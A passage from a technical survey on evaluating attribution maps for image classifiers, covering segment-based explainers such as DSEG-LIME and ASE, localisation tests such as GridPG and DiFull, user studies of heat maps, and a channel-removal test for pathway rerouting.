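SAM's segments overlap and leave gaps, whereas LIME needs pieces that cover the photograph exactly once. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *DSEG-LIME*, solve this in four steps before handing the pieces to LIME:

1. Discard every segment smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange the rest in a tree. The share of segment $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$, or $|s_1\cap s_2|/|s_2|$, determines whether it becomes a child of $s_1$. A car door lies almost entirely inside the car, so it becomes the car's child.
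3. Take the top level of the tree as the pieces. For more detail, the user can add the children of the highest-scoring pieces and run LIME again.
4. Attach any leftover area to the nearest segment.

They tested DSEG-LIME on 50 selected ImageNet photographs with EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network. To make the comparison fairer, they adjusted four older superpixel algorithms to produce about as many pieces as SAM. When they used SLIME, a version of LIME designed to give more stable results, the classifier kept its label in 38 of the 50 photographs when it saw only the pieces DSEG-LIME highlighted. The best of the older algorithms also managed 38. Hiding the highlighted pieces changed the label in 33 photographs, compared with 17 to 22 for the older algorithms.

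SAM's segments were therefore no better than superpixels at capturing evidence sufficient for the classification, but much better at capturing evidence necessary for it. The highlighted areas were similar in size, so area alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps deleting one SAM segment removes the whole animal, while deleting a few superpixels leaves a leg or an ear.

In a separate study, 87 online participants rated explanations for 20 of the photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, the next best algorithm 3.25, and Quickshift 1.99. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

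### Any Segment Explanation

Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (2025), describes a simpler method called Any Segment Explanation (ASE). It combines segments from SAM and SAM 2, and puts everything they leave out into one further "residual" segment. For each segment $i$ it computes two scores on the real classifier, without a stand-in:

$$IS_i=f(x_{i})-f(b),\qquad DS_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i})$$

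Here $x$ is the photograph, $b$ is a blank image, $x_i$ shows only segment $i$ and $x_{-i}$ shows everything else. The insertion score $IS_i$ is how much the classifier's output rises when segment $i$ is added to the blank image, and the deletion score $DS_i$ is how much the output falls when the segment is removed from the photograph. ASE adds the two scores and ranks the segments by the total.

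Suppose SAM finds a cow and a tractor, and the residual segment contains the grass and sky. Suppose also that the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph and 0.05 for the blank image.

| Segment | Output with it alone | Output without it | Insertion score | Deletion score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Residual | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
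| Tractor | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

These figures cover all eight combinations of the three segments, so we can compare the exact Shapley values. They are 0.63 for the cow, 0.23 for the residual and −0.01 for the tractor, which puts the segments in the same order.

With 20 segments, ASE needs 42 runs of the classifier, while exact Shapley values need more than a million. ASE needs fewer runs because it tests each segment only by adding it to an empty image and removing it from the full photograph, but this can miss evidence. For example, a photograph might have four segments, two cow heads and two patches of grass, and the classifier might output "cow" whenever at least one head and at least one patch are visible. No segment is enough alone, and removing any one changes nothing, so ASE gives all four a score of zero, although together they contain all the evidence. Their Shapley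 values would be positive and equal.

Hasić compared ASE with an older method, Explain Any Concept, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, taking the figures for Explain Any Concept from Sun and colleagues' paper. The AUCs below are percentages.

| Network | Insertion, Explain Any Concept | Insertion, ASE | Deletion, Explain Any Concept | Deletion, ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 91.1 | 23.8 | 9.0 |
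| MobileNet-v2 | 74.7 | 90.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 17.3 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

ASE won seven of the eight comparisons and took 1.6 seconds per photograph instead of 60. But it ranks segments by their insertion and deletion scores, and the tests also measure insertion and deletion. If ASE and the deletion test use the same filling, the fall at the test's first step is the deletion score that ASE used to choose that segment. The results show that the ranking meets its own criteria, but they provide much less evidence of how it would perform on a different kind of test. Hasić reports no user study of ASE.

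### What the segmenter decides

In an explanation built from SAM segments, the cow's clean outline comes from SAM, not the classifier. In the example above, hiding the cow lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20. The classifier may have used the texture of the fur, the edge of the body against the grass, or the head alone, and the score would be the same in each case. Telling these apart requires tests inside the outline, such as covering only the head, or painting the whole cow flat brown to remove the fur texture but keep the shape. DSEG-LIME's second level can cover only the head if SAM outlines it separately, but no level of the tree separates texture from shape.

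Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, directly measure how much the segmenter contributes. They built a classifier that computes each logit as a weighted sum of contributions from segments, so the contributions are part of its calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards. On photographs of birds, ranking the segments by contribution scored 56.0% at locating the marked parts of the bird. Ranking them with CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, scored 55.9%, and random pixels scored 4.4%. The classifier's own ranking therefore added almost nothing to what the segments and CLIP achieved.

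The ranking mattered in deletion and insertion tests, but a large part of the result came from segment size. Eisenberg and colleagues set a segment's features to zero instead of replacing its pixels, so these tests need no replacement image.

| Order of the segments | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | 0.444 | 0.670 |
| Largest first | 0.475 | 0.657 |
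| Random, matched for area | 0.497 | 0.647 |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 |

Sorting the segments by size alone achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement over a random order. Large segments in these photographs probably contain the bird, so this isn't purely an effect of area. Still, any segment ranking should have to beat "largest first", and the published comparisons for Explain Any Concept and ASE don't include that baseline.

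The ranking of segments also depends on the formula for the score. Shapley values and ASE measure the total effect of a segment, which favours large ones. XRAI divides by area, which favours small regions with dense attribution. A field of grass might come first in one ranking and last in the other for the same classifier.

When segments are nested, it is hard to tell which one the classifier relies on. If a classifier uses only a car's number plate, ASE gives the plate and the whole car the same score, because showing or hiding either one also shows or hides the plate. Small differences elsewhere on the car then determine whether the viewer sees the plate or the whole car. DSEG-LIME would show the car first and find the plate only at the second level, and only if the plate covers at least 500 pixels.

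The methods also treat leftover background differently. DSEG-LIME attaches it to the nearest segment, so a strip of grass may become part of the cow's segment, and any evidence in the grass will then count as evidence from the cow. Explain Any Concept scores only the segments that SAM returns, so evidence in the leftover area gets no score. ASE scores the leftover area as one residual segment, so unrelated patches of grass, sky and wall share a single score.

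Some evidence, such as haze, a colour cast or a camera fault, can affect the whole photograph. Suppose a classifier recognises a country by the yellowish tint of its photographs, and can detect it from a small area. Hiding one segment leaves the tint visible in the others, so every deletion score is near zero. Every insertion score is high, because any segment shown alone reveals the tint. The tractor, the road and the sky all tie, and the viewer sees whichever comes first. LIME's default filling has a different problem, because it replaces a switched-off superpixel with its average colour, which preserves the tint. Correcting the colour of the whole photograph and running the classifier again would be a much better test, but someone has to suspect the tint first.

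### Comparing named parts across many photographs

The main defence of object-like pieces is that people can name them, and so can check them and compare them across photographs. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, gives the example of a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both. A reader can test this explanation by covering the fretboards in other photographs and seeing whether the prediction changes, which is harder to do with a region that has no name. According to the post, an explanation may use different units from the classifier. LIME explains text classifiers in words, for example, even when they use some other representation internally.

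Hinns and Martens, whose tables exposed the planted watermark on zebras, use segment names to combine results from many photographs. They rank segments by the absolute value of the mean attribution, so positive and negative pixels within a segment cancel out and a part with mixed evidence ranks low. In 100 photographs of chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest for a VGG16 network, followed by other parts of the face. Hinns and Martens widened the segments by two pixels because attribution tended to be highest at their edges, so the ranking doesn't show whether the network used the eyes or the contrast around them.

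The average rank also depends on how often the segmenter finds a part. One version of the calculation ranks a missing part just below the last segment in that photograph. Suppose each photograph contains eight detected parts, and a collar appears in only 10 of 100 photographs but ranks first in all 10. The collar's average rank is then 8.2, near the bottom. Averaged over only the photographs with a collar, its rank is 1. Hinns and Martens therefore report both figures, along with the number of photographs in which each part appears.

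Comparing two classifiers avoids part of the problem, because the segmenter draws the same outlines for both. Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs of actions that nearly always appeared in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls and fishing on water, and a second network on more varied settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person received more attribution in the second network than in the first, and rock and water generally received less. The outlines can't account for that change. The comparison also showed that the second network still relied heavily on the background.

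Finding named parts is becoming easier. *SAM 3* (2025) reports a model that is twice as accurate as earlier systems at outlining every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", but someone still has to supply the phrases.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to list visible attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model to look for them in the photographs. It then averages the classifier's internal features over 100 segments that show an attribute and subtracts the average over 100 segments that show other attributes. The difference is a direction in the feature space that represents the attribute. To keep the shape of each segment from affecting the features, ConEx masks the surroundings in every layer of the network instead of painting them black.

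For a new photograph, ConEx maps where the features point in that direction and combines this map with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then weights each concept $k$ by the share of the class probability that disappears when its region is blacked out:

$$w_k=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus k)}{p(x)}$$

ConEx's final map is the weighted sum over all the concepts of the class. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it had an insertion AUC of 59.1% and a deletion AUC of 8.5%, compared with 58.0% and 9.5% for the best competitor and 54.8% and 12.7% for Grad-CAM. The weights are deletion scores, so a good deletion result is partly built into the method. ConEx also came first on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove without leaving a hole. That result is better evidence, although ConEx received the list of parts in advance.

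A filter in ConEx makes its maps tidier but may make them less faithful. It keeps an attribute only if the segmenter finds it in at least 15% of the class's photographs and the segments sufficiently overlap the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that this may keep incidental background out of the explanation. But the filter would tend to remove background such as grass even if the classifier had used it.

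In the ConEx user study, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, an older method that discovers concepts by clustering segments. Guessing would give 20%. The task measures whether people can recognise the concepts, so a participant could match "floppy ears" correctly every time even if the classifier ignored ears.

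## Comparing highlighted regions with objects that people mark and recognise

A localisation score measures how well an attribution map falls on an object marked in advance by a person. It needs no replacement image, and maps that score well are usually easy to read. But the mark, like a segment's outline, contains no information about the classifier. Some researchers have therefore planted evidence whose influence they control, and others have asked people to do a task using the maps.

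### Scoring a map against a marked object

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box around the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's positive score that falls inside the box. Overlap is the intersection over union of the marked object and the pixels that score above a chosen cut-off. The mark can be a box, a hand-drawn outline or a mask from a segmentation model such as SAM 2.

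Suppose we divide a photograph into 100 patches. A cow fills a box of 20 patches, and its head takes up four of them. One attribution map gives each head patch a score of 1. Another does the same but also gives 12 grass patches a score of 0.5 each. A third gives all 20 cow patches a score of 1.

| Map | Pointing game | Energy-based pointing game | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | hit | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
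| Head and grass | hit | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/32 = 0.13 |
| Whole cow | hit | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

If the classifier relied on the head and the grass, the map in the middle row is the faithful one, yet it has the worst scores. Petsiuk and colleagues raised this objection with their example of a car on a road. They still report results for the pointing game, arguing that a good map should do well on it if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. But people often use the map to find out whether the classifier relies on objects.

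The scores also depend on the photographs. With ResNet50, RISE and class activation mapping hit the box about 90% of the time on PASCAL VOC, but only 55.6% and 58.4% of the time on COCO. COCO scenes tend to contain more objects, and smaller ones, which are harder to hit. A pointing score therefore needs a control on the same photographs, such as the centre-weighted map that beat several attribution methods at finding tumours.

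### Distinctive parts and whole objects

A classifier needs only enough of an object to tell it apart from the other classes, whereas an object mask covers the whole object. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, measured this difference for a ResNet-50, using masks from SAM 2. Coverage is the share of the mask that the map highlights, and spill is the share of the highlighted region that lies outside the mask. The head map in the table above has 20% coverage and no spill.

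On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM's coverage averaged 50 to 60%, and it often missed limbs. LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) often had a spill of 30% or more. Low coverage or high spill does not prove that a map is wrong. In Somani and Prasad's example, a map that highlights only a bird's belly may be faithful to the classifier but is useless as an outline of the bird. A map with high spill can also be faithful, since a classifier may recognise a species partly by its perch or the surrounding leaves.

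The choice of mask and cut-off greatly affects how well Grad-CAM appears to find objects. Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM's average overlap with the true object masks on PASCAL VOC was 0.70. Overlap can never be higher than coverage, because it divides the same shared area by a larger total. The 0.70 overlap and the 50 to 60% coverage must therefore come from different masks or cut-offs.

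Somani and Prasad then combined several maps and used the highest- and lowest-scoring points to prompt SAM 2 to outline the object. The resulting masks had an average overlap of 78.4% with the correct ones, close to the 79.4% of a segmentation model trained on complete outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this largely to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend noisy prompts. SAM 2 may be able to outline a whole bird from a few points on its belly, so a high overlap after this step is very little evidence about the classifier.

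### Grids of photographs

GridPG, the test that puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, replaces the hand-drawn box with a whole cell of the grid. The score for cell $i$ is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

where $x_i$ is the photograph in that cell and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$. Using the whole cell solves the problem of the car and the road, because the road is in the same cell as the car.

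The test assumes that the other three cells contain no evidence for the class. To make this likely, testers use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence when each is shown alone. The assumption can still fail if two cells show different breeds of dog, because the second dog's fur may raise the logit for the first dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs then scores lower, although it may be correct.

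Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this doubt with their DiFull test. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns feature maps into logits. As in the network with a blind zone, no pixel outside a cell can affect that cell's logits. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can affect the logit being explained. If it marks them equally, it scores 0.5.

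*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the work to deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. On GridPG, pixel-level Integrated Gradients put positive scores outside the correct cell nearly as often as inside it. Its result on DiFull was almost perfect, but this follows automatically from the fact that the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. DiFull detects attribution to regions that cannot affect the output, but it doesn't check the scores inside the correct cell, so random scores there would still get full marks.

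Grad-CAM, by contrast, did well on GridPG at the last convolutional layer but worse on DiFull, where it highlighted both copies of the repeated class. It gives each feature map a single weight, so it can't distinguish a dog connected to the logit from one that isn't. LayerCAM avoided this mistake. However, the problem comes from DiFull's separate heads. In an ordinary ResNet, averaging the gradients changes nothing, and both dogs contribute to the logit. The DiFull result is therefore a reason for caution with networks that treat positions differently, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM makes this mistake on every network.

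Occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. RISE did badly throughout. Each of its random masks leaves pixels visible in several cells at once, so irrelevant pixels get credit for appearing together with relevant ones. More masks would average out some of this noise, but Rao and colleagues used only 1,000, far fewer than in the original RISE experiments.

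### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short part of the network after that layer. Integrated Gradients normally goes back to the pixels, which is much harder. The feature maps in the last convolutional layer already respond to things like heads and wheels, which helps any method that starts there. Comparing the two methods in their usual form therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer.

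Rao and colleagues separated the effect of the method from that of the layer by applying every method to the same feature maps and treating the layers before them as fixed preprocessing. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. At early layers, Grad-CAM did poorly. The trend was similar across seven networks. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from the layer at which people use it. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every layer, but only with suitable settings.

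Blurring also closed the gap. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues smoothed pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. The smoothed maps scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning they tended to do well or badly on the same images. GridPG counts only positive attributions, so scattered positive noise in the wrong cell lowers the score. Blurring cancels this noise against nearby negative attributions. It did not work for gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations between layers.

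A filter that wide also makes it impossible to distinguish an animal's eye from its ear. GridPG can't penalise this because it only measures which quarter of the image the scores fall in.

### Recognisable objects that hardly affect the answer

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested whether attribution maps highlight objects that a person would recognise but the classifier barely uses, such as a tractor at the edge of a cow's field. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, both on the same 100,000 images.

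Dogs can't help the scene classifier, since they are as likely to be in a bedroom as in a forest. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing the objects. The scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object classifier's fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing.

For the scene classifier, a faithful map should give the dog a lower score than the scenery the dog covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition more often than the other methods.

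In a harder test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a photograph left all the logits almost unchanged. The attribution of that area should then stay about the same. For most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the attribution changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. The dog was clearly visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp edges. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which probably makes a conspicuous object appear in the map even when it has no effect on the logits.

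They also varied how useful the dog was. When only the bamboo forests in the training data had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog followed this change more closely than any other map's did. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's outline in every case. The plain gradient, which had done well on the other two tests, changed little.

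The map that showed the dog most sharply was among the least faithful, while Grad-CAM's blurry map was among the most faithful. The test images contain pasted objects with hard edges, and Yang and Kim don't claim that the ranking carries over to ordinary photographs, which look different. They see this as an easy test that a method should pass before anyone relies on it for harder cases.

### Pixels that people cannot recognise

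A classifier can also respond strongly to pixels in which people see no recognisable object. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched photographs for the smallest set of pixels that kept a classifier confident in its answer when they replaced all the others with the average colour. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the classifiers needed less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 scattered dots, to stay at least 99% confident. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.14% on average to stay at least 90% confident.

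Four people then tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels showing. They got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown complete images. Colour probably helped a little, since a few blue dots suggest a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. A ResNet20 network was right 92.5% of the time on its own 5% subsets, the same as on whole images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it was no better than guessing.

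Only four people took part, and they had no training images to practise on. But the gap between 19% and 92% is so large that more participants would hardly change the conclusion.

It is less clear that the classifier relies on those pixels when it sees the whole photograph. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table, but the search doesn't rule out that the pizza itself was also sufficient. On CIFAR-10, two search procedures found different sufficient sets for the same kind of network, and a cluster along the bottom edge came from the way one procedure broke ties. The pixels that Carter and colleagues found near the borders of ImageNet photographs may also come partly from the search procedure.

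The sets also depended on the particular network. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly, but a second copy, trained from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues nonetheless argue that the subsets contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on them reached almost full accuracy. Those networks may instead have learned from the arrangement of the pixels. The original network chose which pixels to keep so as to preserve its own answer, and their arrangement may reveal that answer, as Rong and colleagues found when they trained a classifier on masks alone. A random choice of pixels can't reveal the answer in this way, yet networks trained on a random 5% still reached about 50% accuracy, which is better evidence that a small, scattered set of pixels carries information about the class.

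If a classifier depends on such dots, a faithful map of it will look like noise. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against attribution methods that favour maps people find natural, because these methods could make a classifier seem to work as intended when it does not.

### Do the maps help people check a classifier?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a photograph with the label and confidence from a ResNet-34, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The study's 320 lay participants each judged 30 test images with one type of explanation.

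One of the heat maps came from a salient-object detector, a separate model that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. It is a control for maps that are recognisable but contain no information about the classifier. Another came from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the class.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
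|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ significantly, so the classifier's own maps were no more useful than an outline of the main object. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse at judging whether the classifier was right. These percentages come from a deliberately hard selection in which the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, a third of them because of adversarial changes. Someone who always answered "incorrect" would have scored about 67%.

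Nguyen and colleagues also excluded the adversarial images and reweighted the rest to match how often each type occurs in the full collections. A rule that accepted every ImageNet label above a fixed confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heat maps did up to 4 points better. The group with the salient-object detector also improved, so perhaps pointing people to the main object helps them compare it with the label. On dog breeds, people did worse than the confidence rule whether or not they saw a heat map, probably because most couldn't tell the breeds apart themselves.

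Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether localisation scores predict how useful a map is. For 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection, they compared three localisation scores with the share of people who judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM's overlap with the box on ImageNet, and the correlations were close to zero for dog breeds or extremal perturbation. Some photographs had only about two judgements per map, and this noise would weaken the measured correlation even if the relationship were real. Still, people often gave the right answer when the map missed the object almost entirely.

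A smaller test with machine-learning researchers showed a difference in the same direction. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar images.

*HIVE* (2021) reports studies of four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when these were wrong, and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's questionnaires for asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. That paper mainly concerns methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so its objection is weaker for Grad-CAM.

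How much attribution maps help people also depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely across scenarios. This fits the difference between everyday objects and dog breeds, and one failed user study therefore doesn't show that maps are useless for every task.

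*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise anything in a heat map by itself. The study showed 176 people different pictures derived from a photograph of a face, mostly for less than a fifth of a second, and asked which of six expressions each picture conveyed. Longer viewing improved the answers for photographs, line drawings, sketches, and photographs with the unimportant areas masked out, but not for Grad-CAM maps without the photograph underneath. In interviews with 19 other people, participants found the bare maps unhelpful because they showed no facial features. They could use the masked photographs to check whether the highlighted area matched their own reasoning.

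This suggests that most of what people recognise in an ordinary heat map comes from the photograph beneath it. Zhang and colleagues measured what people can tell from a picture at a glance, not whether it helps them catch a classifier's mistakes, so their experiment gives no reason to revise the results of Nguyen and colleagues.

### Good on objects but bad on deletion, and the reverse

When online workers compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, they usually judged Grad-CAM, the less faithful map, to be more focused on the object. Automatic scores can conflict in the same way. Kim and colleagues calculated deletion and localisation scores for ten attribution methods on ImageNet. The table shows their ResNet18 results for five versions of Integrated Gradients, which take different paths from the reference image to the photograph. Their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds the main structure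 of the image before the fine detail. Deletion is the only score for which lower is better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Overlap with box | Overlap with SAM 2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.038 | 0.380 | 67.6% | 0.508 | 0.220 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.038 | 0.350 | 65.8% | 0.499 | 0.208 |
| SAMP | 0.040 | 0.328 | 50.9% | 0.393 | 0.177 |
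| AGI | 0.091 | 0.255 | 55.8% | 0.505 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.097 | 0.256 | 55.8% | 0.494 | 0.180 |

SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on a few pixels, nearly matches the best deletion score, but of all ten methods it has the worst overlap with the box. AGI, which starts from adversarial images, has the second-best overlap, but its deletion score is more than twice SAMP's. Results were similar on VGG16 and InceptionV3. On all three networks, SAMP ranked in the top three on deletion and last on overlap, while AGI ranked sixth on deletion and first or second on overlap.

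SAMP's maps are speckled, with isolated spikes. This may make its deletion score look better than it should, and the same may be true of SmoothGrad. But SmoothGrad did badly on insertion, whereas SAMP has the third-best insertion score of the ten on ResNet18. So SAMP probably does find pixels that matter for the network's output, even though they trace the object poorly.

Kim and colleagues present the localisation results as further support for the faithfulness of their method, which does well in every column, but their own figures give little reason to treat box overlap as evidence of faithfulness. On ResNet18, eight of the ten methods have an overlap between 0.487 and 0.508, while their deletion scores range from 0.038 to 0.124. The box overlaps alone could not have shown which of these eight methods did well on deletion. The overlaps may be so similar because most of the maps give at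 least some score to a large part of the photograph, which would make the overlap depend mainly on the size of the box.

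## Whether a high score shows how the model reached its answer

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the classifier's output, not what happens inside the network. Suppose a classifier recognises a cow mainly by its head. A tester adds the map's top-ranked pixels to a blank canvas, and the probability of "cow" climbs back to 0.9. But those pixels may have activated detectors for black-and-white patches that hardly responded to the full photograph. The map would then get an excellent insertion score despite being wrong about how the classifier reached its original answer.

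In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting. They built an attribution map that exploits it and a way to test for it inside the network.

### A map optimised for the insertion test

Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for the map with the best possible insertion score. For each photograph it adjusts five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. A mask $\alpha$ gives every pixel a value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully visible), and the search minimises

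$$-z_c\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot R\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-kN\Big|$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the class, $x$ the photograph, $R$ the replacement image, $k$ the share to keep and $N$ the number of pixels. The first term rewards a high logit, and the second, with weight $\beta$, holds the mask to the right size. Each mask has to fit inside the next larger one, so the average of the five gives a single ranking of the pixels. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

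The table shows some of the results for ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The two filtered versions and the last column come up below.

| Map | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Ratio after channel removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
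| EQO, loose filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

The unconstrained map has by far the best insertion score in the comparison but also the worst deletion score, which might make a reader who saw both suspicious. But many papers report only the insertion score minus the deletion score, and on that measure the unconstrained map still comes first, with 0.642 against 0.424 for Grad-CAM.

The maps also look oddly fragmented. Across 100 photographs classified with VGG16, the largest connected patch among the top-ranked fifth of pixels held only 2.4% of those pixels on average.

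### Removing the channels behind the original answer

Zhang and McMillan check whether an insertion score depends on the original computation by disabling part of the network and running the test again. They work on the last block of feature maps, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

1. Run the full photograph through the network and record the probability of the predicted class.
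2. Try setting each channel to zero in turn, and keep the one whose removal lowers the probability most at zero.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
4. Run the insertion test with all of the selected channels at zero, and divide the new AUC by the intact one:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion AUC without the selected channels}}{\text{intact insertion AUC}}$$

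The selection is greedy and takes the best single channel at each step, without checking whether another combination would do better. It uses only the full photograph, so the set is the same for every attribution method.

A ratio of 0.4 means that a map keeps 40% of its own insertion score, so an AUC of 0.50 would drop to 0.20. It doesn't mean that 40% of the evidence took another route, because the selected channels are, by design, enough to halve the probability on the full photograph. If the partial images depend on those channels as much as the full photograph does, the ratio should be roughly a little under 0.5. The ratio also depends on when selection stops. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, it was 0.25 when selection continued until the probability had fallen to a quarter, and 0.52 when it stopped at three quarters. The ratios are therefore useful only for comparison with one another.

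The unconstrained map had a much higher ratio than the other methods in the main comparison, which included Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and RISE. Its ratio was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while theirs ranged from 0.357 to 0.424 on VGG16 and from 0.382 to 0.458 on ResNet50. Selecting channels from two earlier layers of VGG16 gave similar results.

As a control, Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of random channels from VGG16. The ratio stayed at about 0.995 for every method, so the number of missing channels can't explain the drop. But many of the random channels probably respond weakly to any given photograph. A fairer control would remove channels that are as active as those removed in the main test but matter less to the class.

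### What the channel test assumes

The test uses the model's computation on the full photograph as the standard. Every partial image changes the activations to some degree, and no value of the ratio marks the point where the model starts reaching its answer in a different way. Zhang and McMillan accept this, and say that their measures can be used to rank methods but not to certify one.

The selected channels are also only some of those the network originally used to reach its answer. Removing them may still leave the class with up to half of its original probability, which comes from other channels the network was already using. A map that strongly activates these remaining channels would get a high ratio without activating any new ones.

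Measuring the effect in probabilities can also hide how much the selected channels contributed. Suppose "cow" leads its only rival by 3 logits on the full photograph, which gives it a probability of 0.95. Removing the selected channels reduces the lead by 3.2, and the probability falls to 0.45. Suppose an optimised partial image instead produces a lead of 8. The same reduction leaves a lead of 4.8 and a probability of 0.99. The ratio is close to 1, although the selected channels contributed exactly as much as before. They were no longer necessary because other channels had added so much. Running the test on logits as well would help to tell these cases apart.

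Setting channels to zero can put the network into a state it never reaches on real images, so the replacement problem can also occur inside the network. Zhang and McMillan tried average values instead, but some ratios then rose above 1, which they found hard to interpret.

The test works less well on a transformer. For DeiT-Small, the test masked the image patches that supported the answer, because the model has no convolutional channels to remove. The unconstrained map had a ratio of 0.453, and AttnLRP, an established method for transformers, had 0.467. The case for rerouting on DeiT-Small depends on other evidence.

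### A black canvas and a filter

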